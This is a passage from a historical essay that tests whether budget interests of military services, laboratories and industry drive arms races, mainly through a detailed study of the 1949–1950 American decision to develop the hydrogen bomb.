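# Budget Interests as a Cause of Arms Races: From the Hydrogen Bomb to Military AI

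## The argument and what would test it

An arms race is a sustained competition between two or more states to build more or better weapons. Britain and Germany competed in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War. Scholars explain arms races in two broad ways, both described in Perlego's *the arms race*. Some argue that states distrust one another because no authority stands above them, so they arm for safety and respond to each other's weapons. Others attribute arms races to domestic pressure groups that gain from armament, above all the armed services and the weapons industry.

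The budget explanation is a version of the domestic explanation. Its supporters think organisations push for weapons because approval brings them money, staff, missions or survival, and that this pressure drives arms races more than foreign threats do. They have applied it mostly to American bombers and missiles of the 1950s. Some critics now apply it to Pentagon spending on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence.

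### Ellsberg's version and Eisenhower's

Daniel Ellsberg made one of the strongest versions of this argument in an interview published as *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Ellsberg was an economist who worked on American nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a think tank serving the US government, and in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions on Vietnam. He said Air Force intelligence overstated Soviet forces because a strong enemy justified a larger Air Force budget, and with it promotions and bases. Industry added to the pressure, he argued, because nuclear weapons bring profits to firms, jobs to districts, donations to politicians and second careers to retired officers, and that "alone is enough, actually, to ensure that these weapons get made". In his account, the Soviet Union then built a comparable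 arsenal, perhaps ten years later, because it wanted to match the American one.

Ellsberg had much better grounds for his claims about the Air Force than for his claims about industry. He had used the Air Force's estimates in his own planning and believed them. His view of corporate lobbying came largely from books he read after finishing his own, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He called the idea "relatively new for me" and said far too few people had researched it.

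Ellsberg also made two different claims about profit. "Enough" means that profit will get a weapon built even if there is no other reason to build it. But he told Mecklin (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine*, that neither the United States nor any other country would have such arsenals if they were not so profitable to the aerospace and electronics industries and the weapons laboratories. That would make profit necessary. A profitable weapon that the government declined to buy counts against "enough". Ellsberg gave an example when he told The Real News Network that the Air Force wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the solid-fuelled ICBMs (intercontinental ballistic missiles) of the 1960s. The government settled on 1,000. The Soviet arsenal counts against the claim that profit is necessary, because the Soviet Union had no private arms firms. Ellsberg's reply, that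 Soviet leaders were matching the Americans, may be right, but then fear or rivalry explains the Soviet half of the race, not profit.

A more defensible reading is that money explains how large the arsenals are and which weapons they contain, but not why they exist. Ellsberg's other remarks fit this reading. He thought that only the threat of nuclear war had kept the Soviets from taking West Berlin, and he would have let the United States and Russia keep roughly 80 to 120 weapons each for the time being. His views imply that some nuclear weapons had a use, so the budget explanation has to account for the thousands beyond that.

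President Dwight Eisenhower made a weaker claim on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. His speech (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*) described a permanent arms industry, a defence establishment of three and a half million people, and yearly military spending above the net income of all American corporations as new in American life. He called the need for this development "imperative", since the country faced a hostile ideology for an indefinite period. Then he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", meaning the armed services and their suppliers as a group with a shared interest.

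Much of the argument depends on Eisenhower's adjectives. "Unwarranted" influence implies that some influence is warranted, and he plainly thought that the country needed a large arms industry. "Unsought" influence requires no plot. An officer who sincerely believes in his bomber may do as much for its budget as a lobbyist who does not, so it would prove little if generals denied acting for money, as Ellsberg agreed they would. Eisenhower was a witness with rare access because he had spent eight years resisting requests for more weapons, but this also made him a party to the dispute. He named no programme that the complex had forced on him. The harm he feared was to American liberties and democratic processes, and he did not argue in the speech that the Soviet Union would build more because American firms wanted contracts.

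### From a gain to an arms race

To get from a budget interest to a dangerous arms race takes four links, and the argument can break at any of them:

1. An organisation or firm gains from a weapon.
2. Its pressure changes the decision, so that the state buys something it would not have bought, or buys more of it, or buys it sooner.
3. The rival state arms in response.
4. The response adds danger, by making war more likely or more destructive.

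Critics of the arms industry tend to be strongest on who gains from a weapon, because that is the easiest thing to document. But gain alone proves little, since somebody profits from every weapon, including those that any prudent government would have ordered. If a service persuades the government to buy a useless bomber and the rival ignores it, taxpayers are poorer and the money is wasted, but there is no arms race. Green makes a similar distinction in *Economics of the Arms Race*. He defines an arms race as an upward adjustment in military stock and personnel, in quantity or quality, and treats military spending separately. Spending totals are also a poor guide to a race because they do not measure how much a change in technology matters.

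In the United States the gain is unusually easy to see, because the Army, Navy and Air Force compete for shares of one defence budget. Each service draws up requirements, which are formal statements of the weapons it needs. The Secretary of Defense and the President fit these under a total, so money for one service's bomber often means less for another's ship. Congress decides how much money to provide and for what, and it can cut a programme the President wants or pay for one he does not want.

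The shares could change considerably. *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent's memoir of defence analysis, puts the Air Force's share at close to 50 per cent in 1959 and never above 39 per cent after 1965. Kent also recalls that the Navy and the Army "vigorously and emotionally" fought a proposal to give Strategic Air Command (SAC), which held the Air Force's nuclear bombers, control of the Navy's Polaris missile submarines. The Air Force's rapid growth strengthened their opposition. The organisational interests were strong, but the services were fighting over who would command the submarines, not how many to build.

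Ordinary budget hearings show the interest in a milder form. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported what the service chiefs told senators about the budget for fiscal 1960. The Air Force chief would have liked to replace his ageing B-47 bombers faster, the Navy chief wanted more money for new ships, the Army chief wanted to modernise weapons sooner, and the Marine commandant regretted a cut in manpower from 189,000 to 175,000. Each chief asked for what his own service used, but he would probably have done so whether he was thinking of his budget or of the next war, since he knew his own service's shortages best.

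Whether a rival's response adds danger depends partly on the decision that provoked it. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up was the state's best way to protect itself. If it was, arming was the right policy even at the risk of provoking a war. If the build-up was poorly matched to the state's situation, it leaves the state less secure and makes war unnecessarily likely. So if the Air Force lobbied for missiles that the country needed anyway, the lobbying may have been unattractive, but it did no harm of this kind. Glaser's distinction is hard to apply because people who disagree about the budget explanation usually also disagree about what the country needed.

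Ellsberg described how a nuclear war could start without anyone wanting one. Land-based missiles sit at fixed sites, and an accurate attack could destroy most of them, so each side has reason to fire its own on warning of an attack, before any explosions. But warnings can be false. In 1979, by Ellsberg's account, the President's national security adviser was about to telephone a report of an attack when the alarm turned out to be an error, and in 1995 Russian officials wrongly told President Yeltsin that an attack was on its way. On this reasoning, every accurate missile one side adds gives the other a little more reason to fire early.

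### Other explanations

The oldest competing explanation is action–reaction, in which a state arms in response to the weapons a rival has or is expected to get. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson put this into equations. It rests on the security dilemma: a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of that and arm too, and all of them may end up less safe. In *Why I Don't Study Arms Races*, published in Political Violence at a Glance, a political scientist gives the example of China, which is building up its navy to keep the Americans away from its coasts. Its neighbours see a larger Chinese navy and buy submarines, which may leave China more threatened than before. He grants that military-industrial interests play some part, but says the security dilemma explained most of what had puzzled him.

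If the action–reaction explanation is right, a state's programmes should follow its rival's in size and timing, and its choices should not depend much on which service or firm stands to gain. A programme should also shrink when the threat does, even though contractors would lose business. If the budget explanation is right, the programme should outlast its original justification and acquire a new one.

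Action–reaction also implies that restraint by one side should bring restraint from the other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a policy institute that rejects this view, notes that opponents of American nuclear modernisation and missile defence have relied on it for decades. A contributor to the institute's proceedings of the same year argues that American programmes since the 1960s were reactions to opponents' arming and aggressive policies, and did not drive those opponents. The contributor cites Britain's recent decision to add modestly to its arsenal, after which senior Russians said there was no need to respond. This is weak evidence, since the same passage suggests that Russia had already been building quickly for over a decade. The objection still matters to the budget explanation, because American contractors can be blamed for the race only if the Soviet Union reacted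 to what they built. Without that reaction, the case for mutual restraint and the third link both fail. Evidence of a Soviet reaction, however, would not by itself show why the Americans built the weapons in the first place.

Biological weapons are a complicated case. President Nixon renounced them, but by Ellsberg's account the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was sure that Nixon was cheating and kept up a huge secret programme of his own. So American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint, although Brezhnev was reacting to an American programme that he had imagined. Mikhail Gorbachev later reportedly told the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant that he kept the work going because the military threatened to overthrow him if he stopped it. The story is third-hand. If it is true, a military organisation fiercely defended its programme even though no shareholders stood to profit from it.

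Another explanation is that one state is aggressive and the others arm to deter it. If so, the aggressor should set its own pace, and concessions should not slow it down. The standard case is Germany in the 1930s. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that Neville Chamberlain hoped to halt the race by settling Hitler's grievances, but the other powers sped up their programmes after the Munich agreement of September 1938. By 1939 Hitler accepted that the race had turned against him and chose to gamble on war while he still could. It is hard to believe that he would have done the same if his opponents had armed less.

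Ellsberg and his RAND colleagues thought they faced a second Hitler with nuclear weapons. If so, the Soviet Union should have built missiles as fast as it could. When American satellites found only a very small force in 1961, Ellsberg concluded that the premise was wrong. He may have inferred too much, since a small force in one year is weak evidence about intentions. Soviet leaders could also have been waiting for a better missile than their first, which Ellsberg himself called inefficient, large and clumsy.

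Technical momentum is the idea that states build weapons because their engineers find that they can, with each design leading to the next. Eisenhower described something similar in his farewell address when he warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". Robert Wiblin, interviewing Ellsberg, gave an example from *The Doomsday Machine*. American planners assumed that hydrogen bombs would replace atomic ones, which multiplied the expected deaths many times over, and nobody seems to have decided that the targets required the change. If momentum is the cause, similar weapons should appear at about the same time wherever the laboratories are good enough, whether or not a contractor lobbies for them. But laboratories have budget interests too, so enthusiasm among scientists who stood to gain nothing is better evidence of momentum than enthusiasm inside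 a weapons laboratory.

The last competing explanation is electoral politics. Politicians may back weapons because voters fear weakness or want work. If so, spending should follow elections and recessions more closely than the fortunes of any service. In 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy claimed that the United States was falling behind in missiles. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that after Kennedy became President, an economics professor who advised him described the Minuteman programme as something the government could expand when a recession threatened and cut back to cool the economy. Used that way, the programme would benefit the President, with the Air Force as a convenient means. Electoral politics and the services' budget interests often work together, because a service that loses an argument inside the Pentagon can take it to Congress.

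### Telling them apart

Disputes over intelligence give the cleanest test because they come close to a natural experiment. Several agencies look at the same evidence, so one can check whether their conclusions follow their interests. Ellsberg recalls that around 1960 the Army and the Navy estimated that the Soviet Union had "a few" ICBMs, while the Air Force estimated far more from the same scanty data. His Air Force colleagues said the other services were keeping the number low to hold down the Air Force's missile budget, which he heard called "treasonous".

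Each side was therefore using the budget explanation against the other. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but a low number suited them, so their accuracy does not show that they were disinterested. Agencies with no missiles to buy make a better comparison. According to Ellsberg, the CIA and the State Department also estimated much too high in 1961, though not as high as the Air Force. This suggests that most of Washington shared an honest error and that the Air Force's budget interest pushed its estimate higher still. Comparing only the Air Force's estimate with the actual number would attribute the whole error to the budget.

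It is harder to establish whether the decision would have differed without the pressure, because the decision cannot be rerun. The evidence is usually indirect: what advisers without a stake recommended, what the President had decided before the lobbying began, and what happened to programmes whose backers pushed just as hard and lost. Occasionally an official comes close to answering the question directly. According to Ellsberg, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, said that he could not really justify more than about 400 Minuteman missiles but that Congress would impeach them if he went below 1,000. If that is accurate, the pressure accounted for about 600 missiles. However, the account is Ellsberg's recollection of the remark decades later, and it does not separate the Air Force's influence from the voters'. Documents from the time are better evidence where they exist.

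Dates provide another test. If the rival's programme began before the weapon that supposedly provoked it, the weapon did not provoke it. The relevant date is the decision to start work, because a missile may enter service many years after it was ordered. A later start is much less conclusive, since the rival may have wanted the weapon anyway and taken longer to build it. Even an early start is not fully conclusive, because states also arm against weapons they expect. Soviet engineers flew an ICBM in 1957, months before the Americans did. They cannot have been copying a working American missile, but they may have been responding to American bombers, which could already reach Soviet cities.

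## The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

President Harry Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. On 31 January 1950, he announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb. Between the two announcements, a few officials, scientists and members of Congress argued in secret about whether to develop it. Most of them spoke for organisations that stood to gain or lose from the decision. Many of their papers are now public, so one can compare what each organisation wanted with what it had at stake.

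### The weapon

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Its size is limited in practice because too much of either metal in one place starts a chain reaction early, and because the metal is very expensive. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The main fuel planned in 1949 was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. It would burn only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers planned to ignite it with a fission bomb. They also expected to need some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily but is very hard to make. In the *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949), Oppenheimer and his fellow scientists explained that the yield had no fixed limit because, once the deuterium ignited, adding more of it would make the explosion bigger, until the bomb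 was too large to carry. Deuterium was also cheap, at cents per gram compared with hundreds of dollars for fissionable material, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989).

Oppenheimer's group considered a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The damaged area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy (100^(2/3) is about 22, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100), so a given amount of explosive energy damages a larger area when it is divided among several smaller bombs. People could therefore honestly doubt whether the "Super", as those involved called it, was worth having.

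### From the Soviet test to a divided Commission

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) dates the discovery of the Soviet test to 3 September, when an Air Force plane flying east of the Kamchatka peninsula collected a radioactive air sample. The test came earlier than any of the services had expected. According to another article in the magazine, the Navy had predicted that the Soviet Union would have no bomb until 1965, the Army had guessed 1960, and the Air Force had said by 1952. The order of these forecasts fits the services' interests, since an early Soviet bomb would do most for the Air Force's budget. But the Air Force's forecast was also the most accurate of the three.

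The proposal for a large hydrogen bomb programme came from a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed and made nuclear weapons, rather than from a military service. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the sequence in The New York Review of Books in 1982. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five members, sent his colleagues a memorandum calling for "an intensive effort to get ahead with the Super". He wanted to commit talent and money on a scale comparable, if necessary, to the wartime atomic bomb project. Three physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller, soon took up the cause and were pressing it in the Pentagon by mid-October. Strauss had meanwhile sounded out Truman through an aide, and Truman encouraged him to press for an early decision.

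At Strauss's request, the proposal went to the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists whose technical advice the Commission had almost always followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, chaired it. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But no experiment short of a full test could show whether a design would work, and they could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs.

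The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. They thought that it might become "a weapon of genocide", that the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic bombs, and that American restraint could set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. They believed the United States could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Galison and Bernstein add that Fermi had reluctantly concluded that America must build the weapon if the Soviets did.

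Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted money and material to go to other nuclear projects, and were not trying to hold down nuclear spending. They urged the AEC to study new plants for fissionable material and told it not to dismiss projects merely because they were expensive. They asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and they strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to raise its yield, provided that tests in 1951 went well. They also wanted new reactors as a source of neutrons, which could make several useful materials including tritium, though the majority insisted that nobody should regard these reactors as a step towards the Super.

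The commissioners then split three to two. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman from Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, set out both sides. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against development "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to develop the bomb if the military agreed. Dean feared that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Smyth thought a refusal would be easier to reverse than an all-out programme. Lilienthal objected that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their defence problems and that the Super would reinforce this belief.

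All five commissioners agreed that Soviet scientists could probably build the hydrogen bomb in about the same time as American ones, and that two programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way". They also agreed that by 1956 the bomb might not let the United States destroy much more area in retaliation than additional fission bombs would. By the Commission's own figures, there was therefore little military reason to hurry, except that the Soviets might build the bomb first.

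### The lobbying and the Joint Chiefs

Lilienthal and his colleagues told Truman that he had to decide soon because Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the Commission, was preparing to act. Members of a subcommittee had just visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and had returned eager for an immediate programme at the highest priority. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, wrote a 5,000-word brief for the President with his staff director, William Borden. By Bundy's account, McMahon also let the White House know, not very subtly, that refusing a crash programme might cause trouble in Congress.

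Coffey writes in *Building the hydrogen bomb* that McMahon took the AEC's report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and read it aloud to them with his own comments. Coffey wrongly calls him a conservative Republican. McMahon was a Democrat, so the threat of trouble came from Truman's own party. He also did not treat the bomb and an agreement with Moscow as alternatives. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) recorded that McMahon, its chairman, had ordered a staff study of the hydrogen bomb in relation to international control in the autumn of 1949.

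Strauss bypassed his colleagues and wrote directly to the president. In a letter of 25 November, published as *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy". He asked for development at the highest priority, subject only to the Defense Department's judgement of the weapon and the State Department's advice on diplomatic consequences. Earlier that month, he had wanted to approach Moscow first.

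The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the services under General Omar Bradley, had given their view two days before. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, so the United States had to find out whether it would work. They thought the country could afford it, though Oppenheimer's committee had just said that nobody could yet estimate the cost. They expected to need fewer hydrogen bombs than fission bombs for the same task, and expected high-yield hydrogen bombs to use ore and factories more efficiently for the same area of damage. In their opinion, these points decisively outweighed any moral objections, and American restraint would not stop anyone else.

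The Joint Chiefs wanted to establish whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and to ensure that no other country got ahead of the United States, but they did not ask for a crash programme. In January they answered the scientists' military arguments in another paper, and Johnson sent their recommendation directly to Truman. According to Bundy, Truman had decided by 19 January that their position "made good sense".

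### Truman's two orders

Officially, Truman was still waiting for advice from a committee he had appointed in November, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson and Lilienthal quarrelled so badly at the first meeting that Acheson stopped holding meetings and talked to each of them separately. The staff work was slow. The AEC's representatives mainly wanted to know what the military would do with a hydrogen bomb, and the officers took a long time to tell them.

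Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Soviet leaders would follow an American example of restraint. All his advisers thought the United States had to assume that the Soviets were going ahead. He drafted a recommendation to proceed. To get Johnson's signature, he removed a paragraph that would have explicitly deferred the decision on development. He also added a general review of military and diplomatic policy to get the signature of Lilienthal, who had hoped such a review would delay any action on the bomb. The three men took the two-page recommendation to Truman on 31 January and met with him for seven minutes.

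Accounts of what Truman said differ. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, reported that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when everyone nodded, said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." In Coffey's version, Truman asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Whichever account is right, he had made up his mind before the meeting.

Truman's order was modest in form. He told the public that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, and he directed the Commission to determine whether such a weapon was technically feasible. The Joint Chiefs soon recommended all-out development, together with the means to produce and deliver the bombs, and in early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

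### What each body stood to gain

The debate over the hydrogen bomb took place under a tight defence budget. Truman disliked heavy spending, and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson kept making cuts after the Soviet atomic test despite growing pressure from Congress. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these cuts worsened a quarrel between the Air Force and the Navy over which would deliver atomic bombs.

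The most public part of that quarrel concerned the B-36, the Air Force's new intercontinental bomber. In April 1949 Johnson cancelled a very large aircraft carrier that the Navy had wanted for its own atomic bombers. The Navy's supporters responded by attacking the B-36, and in October several admirals told a House committee that the bomber was a poor weapon and that mass bombing of cities was bad strategy and immoral. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Navy's chief, supported them and lost his post. Strauss's memorandum and Oppenheimer's report also date from that October.

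Neither service would have to pay for the hydrogen bomb itself. The Atomic Energy Commission developed and built nuclear weapons out of its own appropriation, so the Air Force could ask for a new bomb without giving up any aircraft. But the Air Force still had something to lose, even if it wanted the hydrogen bomb for its own sake. An all-out programme would divert uranium-235 and slow the growth of the fission stockpile, and reactor neutrons used to make tritium could not also make plutonium.

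| Body | What it stood to gain or lose | Position it took |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Perhaps a second project on the wartime scale; less material for the fission programme it already ran | Three to two against |
| Los Alamos | A large new task, after losing much of its sense of mission when the war ended | Teller campaigned for it; other weapons scientists disagreed |
| Air Force | A much bigger bomb for SAC and a stronger claim to the atomic mission; fewer fission bombs for a time | For |
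| Navy | Little, and a further advantage for its rival's bombers | Joined the Joint Chiefs in favour |
| Army | Little; strategic bombing competed with ground forces for money | Joined the Joint Chiefs in favour |
| State Department | No money; a wider review of foreign and defence policy | Acheson in favour; George Kennan, his planning chief, sceptical |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | A larger programme to supervise, and credit for strength | McMahon strongly for |

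The Air Force and McMahon's committee fit the budget explanation. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, told the committee that the Super would become the major weapon in SAC's arsenal, as his service would be expected to want. The AEC and the Navy fit less well. The AEC would have received and spent the money, yet most of its members voted against the programme. The Navy had spent October attacking the idea of bombing cities, but in November it joined in recommending the largest bomb yet conceived for that purpose. Condit's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* lists Admiral Forrest Sherman, Denfeld's successor, among the service chiefs under Johnson. As a new chief, Sherman had reasons to avoid another fight, and a joint memorandum can hide considerable private reluctance, so the Navy's signature is weaker evidence than a separate Navy paper would be.

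The budget explanation predicts nothing if votes for and against more money both count as budget interest. This is the problem with explaining the AEC's vote by saying that the majority was protecting its existing fission programme, although it may have been.

### The case for organisational interests

*Super Bomb* (Young and Schilling, 2019) is the fullest archival study, based on newly released papers and early interviews with more than sixty people involved. It traces the dispute to the distinct interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. It also describes the dispute as in many ways a proxy battle over strategic bombing, including SAC's role and whether the country should rely on bombing cities. After the Super's opponents lost, they argued for battlefield nuclear weapons and air defence instead.

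The documents of 1949 support much of this. Oppenheimer's committee opposed the Super and asked for battlefield weapons in the same report. Conant thought that relying on the hydrogen bomb would lead the country to neglect conscription and conventional forces, which he considered the proper answer to the Soviet atomic bomb. The evidence about money comes from a little later, when the government put Oppenheimer through a security hearing in 1954. Bundy attributes part of the hostility towards him to his support for battlefield weapons and air defence, which the Air Force "detested as competitors for funds and fissionable material".

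Organisations have interests besides money. An Air Force general who believed that bombing would win the next war had a doctrine to defend as well as a budget. Conant had no service budget to defend, but he held his view of the Strategic Air Command just as firmly. Young and Schilling's evidence is good support for bureaucratic politics, which explains decisions as bargains among agencies, but weaker support for the narrower claim that money drove the result.

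Schilling had made a related argument in 1961, in "The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide without Actually Choosing". He thought that Truman had taken the smallest step that would keep the agencies together. His order to find out whether the bomb would work gave its supporters a programme without committing anyone to producing or using the weapon, and opponents got their policy review. Acheson's two concessions are the kind of trade that Schilling had in mind.

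Bargaining explains the wording of the recommendation better than it explains Truman's choice. Truman had made up his mind by 19 January, before Acheson had finished bargaining, and for that reason Bundy considers the committee's work skilful but "not central to the president's decision". Bargaining also does not explain why the compromise favoured going ahead. If the agencies had all been content to leave the Super alone, the smallest step would have been to do nothing.

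The other difficulty is technical. Both Oppenheimer's committee and the AEC had said that the only way to find out whether the Super worked was to build and test one. If the scientists succeeded, an order to determine feasibility would therefore produce a hydrogen bomb. Acheson recognized this and accepted that production would follow quickly once the bomb was shown to be feasible. Although the January decision cost little at first, it made production likely.

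The initial commitment was small, but the design was too vague for an estimate in dollars. Teller had thought in 1944 that about a hundred scientists and technicians would be enough. The early work was mostly theory, done at an existing laboratory, and Truman could truthfully tell the public that the Atomic Energy Commission was continuing what it had been doing. The expensive parts were the reactors, the tests and the aircraft, and he had not ordered those in January. No large budget was at stake on 31 January, so a fight over money cannot explain much of that day's decision. But a small sum is easier to win, and it can create the organisation that asks for a larger one.

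### Fear, politics and timing

The timing fits the budget explanation poorly. No service had made a strong case for the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test. Air & Space Forces Magazine considers Strauss's memorandum of 5 October the first clear proposal for one, and the Joint Chiefs were still preparing a detailed requirement even after their November memorandum. The Air Force had already wanted money and the atomic mission in 1948, so if those wants had been enough, it would have asked for the hydrogen bomb then. The change came in September 1949, when Americans learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

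A commissioner, a senator and some physicists were the first to use the Soviet atomic test to press for the hydrogen bomb, and Bundy's account of the lobbying does not mention a single manufacturer. The episode therefore offers little support for Daniel Ellsberg's claim that corporate profit is enough to get such weapons made. The military services may have been waiting for an excuse to demand the bomb, in which case the Soviet test gave them an occasion for the demand but did not cause it.

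The scientists had also been interested in a hydrogen bomb long before it could serve anyone's peacetime budget. Fermi and Teller discussed the idea over lunch in early 1942. In June 1945 a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence put fusion first on its list of things to develop. Teller spent nearly the whole last year of the war on the hydrogen bomb while most of his colleagues were finishing the atomic bomb. In April 1946 he told a conference at Los Alamos that it could probably be built within two years, but most of his audience did not believe him. This looks like technical momentum, because although Teller may have wanted a laboratory for his bomb, he plainly wanted the bomb first.

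Most of his colleagues changed their minds, some of them several times. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi backed the Super during the war, turned against it in late 1945 and favoured work on it again by 1947. From then until September 1949, Oppenheimer and Conant endorsed the AEC's efforts to develop it, despite some doubts, and then opposed it again. Lawrence opposed it in 1945 but vigorously supported it in 1949. If positions followed institutional interest, they should have been steadier, because Oppenheimer chaired the same committee when he supported the bomb and when he opposed it. On 21 October he thought exploration of the Super was unavoidable, but less than ten days later he opposed any development. Bundy suspects that he was reacting to the lobbyists.

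The recommendations of people with no budget to protect are a better test of whether budget interests drove the decision. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reached the same conclusion as the Joint Chiefs, even though his department would get no money from the bomb and the thought of a new arms race had depressed him. The Navy had pushed hard for a new carrier under the same President and the same tight budget, and lost, so pressure from a service was clearly not enough to move Truman in 1949.

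Fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was enough, or very nearly enough, to explain Truman's decision. That fear rested more on assumption than on intelligence. Nobody in Washington knew whether a Soviet programme existed, and the majority of Oppenheimer's advisory committee thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade. But all five atomic energy commissioners believed that Soviet scientists could build one, and whether they could was the only question Truman asked on 31 January. The September air samples had already shown that American forecasts of Soviet progress could be wrong by years, so he did not need an alarming Air Force estimate to fear a Soviet bomb.

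Domestic politics also put pressure on Truman to develop the bomb. In the previous few months the Communists had won in China and Alger Hiss, a former State Department official accused of passing documents to a Soviet agent, had been convicted. Coffey even argues that Truman did not weigh strategy at all and "just needed to look tough". He weakens this argument by counting among the pressures the confession of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Fuchs confessed only four days before the decision, and Truman had held his view since at least 19 January. Bundy accepts the technical case, made later by the physicist Herbert York, that the United States could safely have waited, but still thinks that no president could have stood aside while the Soviets appeared to pull ahead.

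Organisations did affect the options Truman had. Bundy regrets that the United States did not propose to Moscow a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which it could have policed with the same air sampling that had detected the Soviet atomic test. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something similar, but nobody developed the idea or asked the two physicists to explain it. The staff who served the committee of three kept to their own agencies' business, which did not include plans that combined physics with diplomacy. Secrecy made this worse. Kennan, who was supposed to be advising Acheson on the subject, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, and Oppenheimer's committee kept quiet as instructed while supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban, and he ranks distrust of the Soviet Union above bureaucratic narrowness as a cause.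 But he makes a good case that narrow agency agendas shaped the decision more than any agency's wish for a bigger budget.

There was a budget interest in the hydrogen bomb, most obviously in the Air Force and at Los Alamos, but it probably did not change the decision to go ahead. It more likely sped the decision up. McMahon's threats and the spreading press stories made Truman want an answer in January, whether or not the staff work was finished. In a slower process, officials might have seriously considered the test ban.

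The March order is harder to judge. The Soviets had tested nothing new in those weeks, and the Joint Chiefs had moved from asking whether the bomb would work to requesting aircraft and factories for it, though no one yet had a working design. A military service that expected a large programme would behave this way. But Fuchs's confession had become public within days of Truman's January announcement, and officials now knew that a man who had worked at Los Alamos had been passing atomic secrets to Moscow since 1941. That news might have led even a government with no budget interests to speed up the work.

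## The second laboratory, battlefield weapons and bomb production, 1950–1954

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, less than four months after Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb. American defence spending more than tripled between fiscal 1950 and fiscal 1953, so the Navy and the Air Force could each have most of what they asked for and no longer had to fight over a single carrier or bomber. But bomb material stayed scarce for several more years. Plutonium and uranium-235 came from a handful of plants, and a kilogram that went into a bomb for SAC could not go into a shell for the Army. So the nuclear quarrels of these years were less about money than about who would design the bombs, who would get the material, and how quickly the country should make more of it.

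### The campaign for a second laboratory

Edward Teller wanted a laboratory that would put the hydrogen bomb first. In 1950 he and the physicist John Wheeler wrote that Los Alamos might not be able to answer all the important questions alone, and suggested moving some of the work to a second laboratory at Princeton. According to NEI Magazine, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, suspected Teller of trying to set up a competitor.

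Teller's main complaint was that Los Alamos was too slow, but his own design caused much of the delay. Fitzpatrick's *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a history of the bomb's materials problem, describes calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others in 1950, which showed that the Super, as Teller had conceived it, would need far more tritium than anyone had expected and might not ignite even then. In March 1951 Teller and Ulam reported on a different design, which compressed the fusion fuel before igniting it. Oppenheimer's advisory committee, which had opposed the Super in 1949, backed the new design in June, and by September Los Alamos had committed to developing it.

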